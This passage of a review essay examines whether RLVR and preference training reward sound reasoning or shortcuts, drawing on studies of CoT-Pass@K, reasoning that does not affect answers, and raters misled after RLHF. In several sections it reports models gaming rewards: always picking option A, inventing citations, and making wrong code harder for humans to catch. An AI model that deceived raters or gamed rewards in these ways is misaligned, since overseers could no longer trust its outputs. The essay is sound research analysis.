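*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the main empirical case for the selection argument. It responds to a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem gives the right answer. RLVR models beat their base models at small $K$, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as $K$ grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

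Wen and colleagues object that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and Pass@K counts that as a success. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, also requires the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to be correct and complete. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses meet both requirements,

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

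If four of eight responses have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning, Pass@2 is about 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

They also prove a theorem about GRPO. Let $p$ be the current share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning. In a large group, with $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages approach

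$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{unsound: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and becomes more common. The theorem also requires rewards to vary within a group, since otherwise $\sigma$ is zero.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. For a prompt on which the model reasons soundly half the time, if $\alpha$ is 70% and $\beta$ is 50%, as in the rebalanced data, sound reasoning gets an average advantage of about 0.20. With the original rates of 70% and 80%, it gets about −0.12, and by the same formula, training makes it rarer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias from pretraining can happen to give right answers, and that training may then reinforce it.

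Selection on a single prompt also has a limit. The exact solution behind DPO preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses. So if sound reasoning succeeds 70% of the time and shortcuts succeed 50% of the time, even very strong training would raise the share of sound reasoning only from 50% to about 58%. A larger rise must come from learning that carries over between prompts. For example, a model might learn to check its work on problems where guessing fails, and then also check it on problems where a guess would have been right.

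To test this, Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, on five sets of maths and science problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the RLVR model had a higher CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions without RLVR. There was no benefit on Minerva, which has many physics problems, while the RLVR training data had only maths.

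CoT-Pass@K can rise even if the reasoning behind right answers gets no better on average. If the share of a model's right answers that rest on sound reasoning stays at half while its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, CoT-Pass@1 rises from 20% to 30%. That share is therefore the more relevant measure. Wen and colleagues tracked it in their own training run and found that it rose steadily from the first steps, on both easy and hard questions.

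This is the strongest evidence for the selection argument, because it suggests that sound habits carried over between prompts. But the rise was slow: after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. At that point GRPO gets almost no training signal from these questions, because nearly every response in a group earns the same reward. Uesato and colleagues had already studied solutions that reached right answers through unsound reasoning in 2022.

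Later results are mixed. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) supports Wen and colleagues. In 7-billion-parameter models, RLVR generally reduced mistakes in deriving probabilities, copying numbers and arithmetic more than supervised training on reasoning chains did. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made the individual steps in solutions to grade-school maths problems fit together better, but did not guarantee that the whole solution was valid.

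*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a clearer failure in models that answer questions about images. RLVR raised accuracy, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent with their own reasoning did not change, so the net gain came from correct answers that the reasoning did not support. The share of correct and consistent responses is close to what CoT-Pass@1 measures, so Wen and colleagues' result may not extend to visual questions. The comparison does not show whether the models needed the images, which is what blind training tests.

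Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, at 13 points during RLVR. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. The model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the classifiers did no better at the end of training than at the beginning. A similar classifier could distinguish early versions of the model from late ones using activations at the final answer, but could barely do so using activations at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented errors.

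That conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. A model can make fewer mistakes without getting better at representing mistakes that someone else has planted. The first version of the model they examined had also been trained for 200 steps, so they could not have seen any earlier change. Wen and colleagues, using a different model and training set-up, saw gains within the first 20 steps.

The choice of model may also matter. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that spurious rewards also improve Qwen2.5 models. Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, so improvement in those models is weaker evidence that rewarding correct answers was the cause.

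### Answers that do not depend on the written reasoning

A judge who finds the written reasoning sound still cannot tell whether the model used it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this directly. They cut the reasoning off after each of its $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability of its eventual answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

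$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

Their other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning makes sense by itself. They delete the answer from the text and ask a second model, GPT-4o mini, to derive an answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match.

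When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle, CIR fell on 19 and SR on 17. Some of the reasoning became almost empty. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

The researchers then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did about 5 percentage points better on average. On puzzles where at least one measure had ended high, the model that reasoned first did 18 points better. This pattern fits the selection argument quite well, because training on the reward kept reasoning useful where it helped and let it decay where it made no difference.

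Low CIR does not prove that the model took a shortcut, because it may still have used the evidence. The same is true of the missing thinking blocks in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments. The model no longer leaves a written record that someone else could check, which matters for monitoring but is a different problem from ignoring the evidence.

The results were better on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that CIR and SR improve when a model cannot learn a task without better intermediate reasoning.

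Yet one of the solutions printed to illustrate the improvement is unsound. The problem asks for the area between the lines $y=|x|$ and $y=-|x|+3$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which is the wrong shape but has the same area. An outcome reward would give this solution full credit. CIR and SR would not necessarily detect the mistake either, because they measure whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is true.

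In one of two fixes they tried, Yu and colleagues trained the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then applied RLVR. They did this for eight puzzles on which CIR and SR had both fallen close to zero. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without any examples. Larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy, from roughly 30% with none to between 50% and 63%. This agrees with Barzilai and colleagues' result that a model must reason well enough at the start for the reward to favour reasoning.

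The other fix adds CIR or SR to the reward. Raising either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues also removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, to check that the model was not just copying the question into its reasoning to make it look complete, and the gains remained. Rewarding CIR could still encourage a model to delay settling on an answer, which would raise the score without improving the reasoning.

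Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested a cue that never fails. They turned grade-school maths problems into four-option questions and trained models on them with GRPO, with the right option always A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn all of it by choosing A without reading the question. By the break-even rule, this cue earns more reward than any reasoning that is right less than 100% of the time.

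When the researchers then shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled options and about 26% after training on the version where A was always right. The larger Qwen2.5 models were much less affected. One possible reason is that when a model already solves nearly every problem, all the responses in a group are usually right, so GRPO has little signal with which to push the model towards A. However, the Llama result shows that size alone did not protect a model.

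Some of the affected models could still do the maths. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculates that one carton of juice costs \$2 more than another, then chooses A, although A is \$3 and D is \$2. A strict check for the correct number in the reasoning found such contradictions in 19% of this model's test answers, and a more lenient check by GPT-4.1 mini found them in 66%. During training, the same correct calculation followed by A would have counted as fully sound under CoT-Pass@K, even though the choice of A would have been a shortcut that did not depend on the calculation.

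The order of training may have made the shortcut easier to learn. The models first had to answer with a single letter, then with a letter followed by reasoning, and finally with the reasoning first. They could therefore have learned to choose A before they had a chance to write out a calculation.

Further training on shuffled options removed the habit of choosing A from some models but not others. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. Rebalancing the data afterwards therefore does not always work as well as starting with balanced data.

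### What preference pairs teach

The selection argument is simplest when a program rewards right answers, but developers can also use right and wrong answers to build preference pairs. If selecting for right answers favours sound reasoning, training on pairs that prefer a right solution to a wrong one should improve a model's reasoning, and training on pairs that prefer the wrong solution should worsen it.

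In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on the smaller Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 maths problems. They ran four versions, which preferred right solutions over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Nemotron-8B's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the version. Right over wrong gave the best result and wrong over wrong the worst, but even preferring wrong solutions over right ones raised the score.

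Comparing the two opposite versions gives a rough estimate of how much the labels mattered. The right-over-wrong version gained 1.9 points, and the wrong-over-right version gained between 0.8 and 1.9. If reversing the labels reverses their effect, they account for at most about half a point of the 1.9-point gain, and the other 1.4 points or more came from something the two versions share. Differences this small may also be partly due to chance.

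It is not clear why both versions helped. They expose the model to the same solutions, so it may have benefited from practice on the problems or from small changes in style. On science and engineering questions, the versions that rejected wrong solutions scored slightly higher (57.3% and 57.1%) than those that rejected correct ones (56.7% and 56.6%). Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

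Their preferred explanation is that the model learns from differences in reasoning quality between the two solutions in each pair. They tested this on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Another model rated every solution on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and whether each step followed from the last. Training on only the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in a given quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Gaps in step-by-step coherence were the most consistently useful for choosing pairs.

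This supports the idea that preferences over whole solutions can carry information about reasoning, even when nobody labels the steps. But the evidence for coherence in particular is weak. Stronger models scored higher on all five qualities at once, and on hard maths the 5,000-pair sets came within 0.65 points of the full set whichever quality Lee and colleagues used. Pairing solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model with solutions from the 3-billion one, without checking the answers, also worked about as well as pairing right and wrong DeepSeek-R1 solutions whose answers had been checked. A model can apparently learn from the difference between two weak solutions even if neither is a good example to copy.

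Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, asked what happens when the preferred responses also share a useless cue. They compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. In each dataset, the misleading pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table gives average accuracy across three Llama models, first with 10% and then with 90%:

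| Task and misleading pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: right answers are always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Document questions: right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Document questions: right answers come late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
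| Document questions: the chosen reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

DPO looks resistant to misleading cues, but without scores for the original models, it is hard to tell resistance from a lack of learning. The selection argument would predict resistance in the maths sets, because correctness separated good responses from bad ones more reliably than the cue did. However, DPO may also have changed the models very little. Its scores on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% almost regardless of the data. It also made only one pass through the data, while SFT made three with a learning rate nearly seven times as high.

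Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model picked up the cue, since a model that starts adding unnecessary dates to its answers can still get them right. It is more informative on the "no answer" set, because a model that copies this pattern fails on most ordinary questions. SFT reduced accuracy most there, but preference training reduced it too. With KTO, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 29.7% to 6.9%, while the 70-billion-parameter model fell only from 34.1% to 31.2%.

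## Whether raters can tell grounded answers from convincing ones

Whether preference training favours shortcuts depends partly on whether raters notice when an answer isn't based on the evidence. Lang and colleagues proved that certain failures can occur when a rater sees only part of the work, but finding out how often they occur requires studies of real raters.

Most of these studies test whether raters notice that an answer is wrong, or how raters respond to a source that doesn't support a claim, which is slightly different from measuring grounding. A rater looking for errors could not have caught GPT-4o guessing about oil prices, because the guess was right.

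### Approval before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method described earlier, to train two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and had people judge outputs from before and after training.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A version of Llama 2 had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.

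For the second task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. There were too few human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated a rater. A program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, but it counted as correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34 per problem. The simulation was reasonable, since its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

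Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each passage answer and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

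| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If about half the answers were right, raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

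Even before training, the readers got more than 40% of their verdicts wrong. This is not surprising, since most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when raters have time to read the evidence. It also used small models that are now old, and the programming reward came from a rule rather than people.

In a further run, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. But raters' approval of these more accurate models rose only slightly or even fell.

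### A model that could not read the passage

The passage results now look weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning, which GPT-4o judged too little to settle the question in about 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

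On most questions, then, the model could not give a grounded answer, and the reward model could not detect one. Defenders of outcome rewards would expect training to fail under these conditions, because careful reading could earn no more reward than guessing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward after making three changes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passage but kept the other two changes, accuracy ended up little better than chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the evidence.

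The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, but it doesn't explain why the model in training shouldn't be able to read the text it has to answer questions about.

The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human raters, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong may have become more convincing, as in the original study. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The programming result is still the better evidence that training against a crude imitation of a rater can make errors harder for real raters to find.

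*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of responses receiving the evaluator's top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims, also became more common on one of its benchmarks. The ratings measured satisfaction, however, and the evaluator might still have caught the problems if asked to look for them.

### Citations that do not support the claim

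Citations are a useful test because they are supposed to show what an answer is based on. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared responses from two models with access to web search. For about 780 conversations, the researchers had a Gemini model read the cited pages and decide whether each one supported the attached claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

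They then added the citation counts to a Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the probability that a user prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\beta d\big),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, and $d$ is A's lead in citations of a given kind, rescaled so that different features are comparable. The coefficient $\beta$ describes how strongly that lead goes together with winning. It was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between two models of equal strength, a lead of one unit in either kind corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning, compared with 50% for no lead.

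Users may have preferred responses with more irrelevant citations because those responses covered more ground. A response that covers more usually makes more claims and so has more citations of every kind. Longer responses also did better, with a coefficient of 0.334. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, and the coefficients don't establish that irrelevant citations themselves win votes. They found no significant effect for contradicting citations, but in a sample this small that doesn't prove that users overlooked the contradictions.

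Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether citations affect trust. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how far they trusted its short answers. Participants saw either no citations, one citation or five. Some of those who saw citations got random links taken from other people's questions.

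Citations raised participants' trust in an answer even when the links were random, though relevant links raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They looked at a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, and they tended to have less trust in the answers they checked. The link between checking and lower trust is again only a correlation, because people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

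The chatbot did not use even the relevant links to write its answers. Ding and colleagues found them by running a web search on each finished answer, yet the links increased participants' trust in the answers. A rater who checks such a link may confirm that the claim is true, but will learn nothing about how the model reached it.

If raters favor answers with more citations, training could teach models to invent them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models at different stages of training and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pretraining) to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

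That preference model stands in for a careless rater, and no people took part. Naboulsi considers reward hacking a possible but unproven explanation, since models that have learned to follow instructions may invent sources simply because they were asked for them. His prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting also failed.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied confident wording, a cue that needs no citations. They told several models to answer either cautiously or with great confidence, and hid this instruction from the raters. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers themselves carefully checked a subset of 300. The table covers factual mistakes and statements that misrepresent information in the prompt. The second kind of error is closer to a failure of grounding.

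| Style of response | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Prompt misrepresented: crowdworkers | Prompt misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors and ranked the styles in reverse order of accuracy. They judged the confident responses the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Random mistakes would not produce this reversal. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' verdicts could learn to prefer the style with more errors.

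In the earlier worked example, training raised the share of confident answers from 40% to 83%. Using the researchers' figures for the cautious and confident styles, that shift would add about two percentage points to the rate of misrepresented prompts and about five to the rate of factual errors. The harm would be real but limited. This estimate is rough because the researchers checked only a few dozen responses in each style. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

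Hosking and colleagues also asked separate groups to rate quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. The researchers could not tell whether confidence made responses seem better or whether better responses seemed more confident. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered the overall score, but much less than a refusal to answer did. So raters do penalise these errors when they notice them, but they often miss them, and other qualities can outweigh them.

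### What raters catch, and what helps them

Defenders of human feedback can reply that raters catch many errors, especially when the errors are visible and the raters have suitable tools. Hosking and colleagues sometimes included a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so ignoring the prompt altogether is a poor way to earn approval. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They declined to approve about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before preference training and about 52% of those it wrote afterward.

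*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent measure, from fact-checking. Crowdworkers checked 1,918 single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. They could search the web, and they rated about 25 sentences an hour. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The workers did much better than the readers on QuALITY, but a single sentence is also far easier to check than an argument about a long passage.

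Voting improves accuracy only modestly, which suggests that the raters shared many of their mistakes. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But some sentences are harder to judge than others, and a plausible falsehood can fool most of a group at once. Adding raters reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct the ones that most raters make.

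Better tools helped raters more. Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that searched the web, collected evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. It was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The human majority was right on 71.3% of those sentences. Sending them to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This implies that the assisted raters were right on about 85% of the doubtful sentences, although practice may explain part of their improvement.

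Raters who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence along with the evidence relied on the AI too much, including when it was wrong, while raters who saw only the evidence did not. As raters gained experience, seeing the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. None of these raters were specialists in the subjects they checked, so the results are weak evidence of what a doctor or a lawyer would catch in their own field.

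Even expert raters sometimes disagree with users. In a check of 100 votes from Search Arena, three expert annotators agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knew exactly what they wanted from the answer.

### Close calls

Raters may also pay less attention to their choices than their explanations suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between paired chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. The study tested attention and memory rather than accuracy, and participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. Even so, the result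 means that a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the rater checked anything before choosing.

Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen model judges, telling each one that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. The models resisted partly by rereading the reasons they had just written. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most judges also changed their answers when Wu openly pressed them to, but this matters less for training because normal labelling doesn't involve such pressure.

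The effect of rating mistakes on a reward model depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels in a preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs that were hardest to separate, the reward model lost nearly all of its ability to tell better responses from worse ones. Reversing the same number of easy pairs left most of that ability intact. A grounded answer and a convincing substitute will often be a hard pair, so raters who are right about most comparisons may still provide very little training signal in favor of the grounded answer.

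## Whether preference labels can be predicted without reading the question

Researchers can look for patterns in raters' choices by hiding the question and testing whether a simple program can still predict which response the raters preferred. If it can, a reward model could also predict the raters' choices well from the responses alone, without checking whether a response fits its prompt.

A model trained on only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. The best-known examples come from natural language inference (NLI), a simpler task than rating chatbots, where researchers have worked out fairly carefully what can be concluded from them.

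### Guessing the label from half the input

In NLI, a model is given one sentence, the premise, and classifies a second sentence, the hypothesis, as something that must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). The Stanford NLI dataset, SNLI, contains about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

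Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, a basic program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, though without the premise it should have done little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

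In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural classifier on ten NLI datasets, giving it only the hypothesis. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and no better on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset that other researchers had generated automatically from descriptions of events, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result was 80.6%. The largest gains over guessing the most common label came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses.

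### Where the telltale words come from

The SNLI instructions used the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one described puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction described the pets on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues found traces of this example throughout the dataset. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment, and neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause.

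Workers also had habits of their own. To contradict a caption about almost any activity, it's enough to write that the person is asleep. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $l$ with the proportion

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

When three labels are equally common, an uninformative word scores about 0.33 for each. In SNLI, "sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction and "Nobody" scored 1.00. "Tall" scored 0.93 for neutral, because inventing a detail is an easy way to write something that might be true.

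Length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Workers seem to have produced some entailments just by deleting words from the premise, since every word came from the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

These patterns are annotation artifacts. They don't make any single label wrong, since a sleeping dog isn't running through a field. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that a person who inspects examples one at a time can't see the artifacts, because they appear only across the whole dataset.

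Replacing the workers with language models made the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions. Many of the words that gave away the label came from the instructions, as they had with human writers.

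The models' hypotheses also contained artifacts similar to those in human ones. A classifier trained only on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on human hypotheses it hadn't seen. These models are now old, and the researchers did no filtering, so the figures don't describe carefully built modern datasets. But they show that replacing crowd workers with a model doesn't by itself remove artifacts. This matters for preference data because models write most of the responses and often choose the labels too.

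Some cues that work without the premise are not flaws in the data. In the dataset where Poliak and colleagues' classifier beat the best published result, it correctly accepted that some experts "were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. General knowledge is enough to judge both claims without the premise. Successful predictions made without the question are much harder to interpret for chatbot responses, because a response can be rude, garbled or false whatever the question was.

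### What a high or low score proves

Gururangan and colleagues took their result as a sign that NLI models were relying on shortcuts. They split the SNLI test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones.

The gap suggests that the full models used some of the same cues. But a copy of the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero on the hard questions by construction, and the full model scored 72.7%, so it must have used something else as well.

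Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples whose label a simple model could guess from the cues, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, she rides the ox across the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get the new example wrong.

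RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT trained on ordinary SNLI, labeled about 73% of 300 edited SNLI examples correctly, compared with 91% on the normal test. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored only 16% on the edited examples, well below chance. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise even though its training data allowed a simpler method. It did worst on examples edited from neutral to entailment, at 42%, possibly because the added details typical of neutral hypotheses are an especially strong cue.

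A high partial-input score therefore shows that a shortcut is available, just as image-free controls do for questions about pictures. To find out whether a model uses the shortcut, researchers have to change either the cue or the evidence and keep the other fixed. Srikanth and Rudinger changed the evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that locate errors in the work of AI agents, moves a cue within a record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

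A low score proves even less, because a cue may depend on both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues built an extreme example by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Word A with word B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral, and the other words followed the same pattern. Each word appeared equally often with every label, so neither word alone helped predict the label. A model that saw both words could identify the label without understanding either sentence.

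They then found a milder case in the real data. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. For one hypothesis, "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera". That word alone doesn't contradict the sentence, but people in photo captions smile at cameras, and the training data contained several similar contradictions.

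For the same reason, developers can't clean a dataset just by deleting the examples that a partial-input model solves. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, where it would become a new cue. A reward model might also favour responses that repeat words from the prompt, which no test on responses alone would reveal.

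### Scoring solutions without the problem

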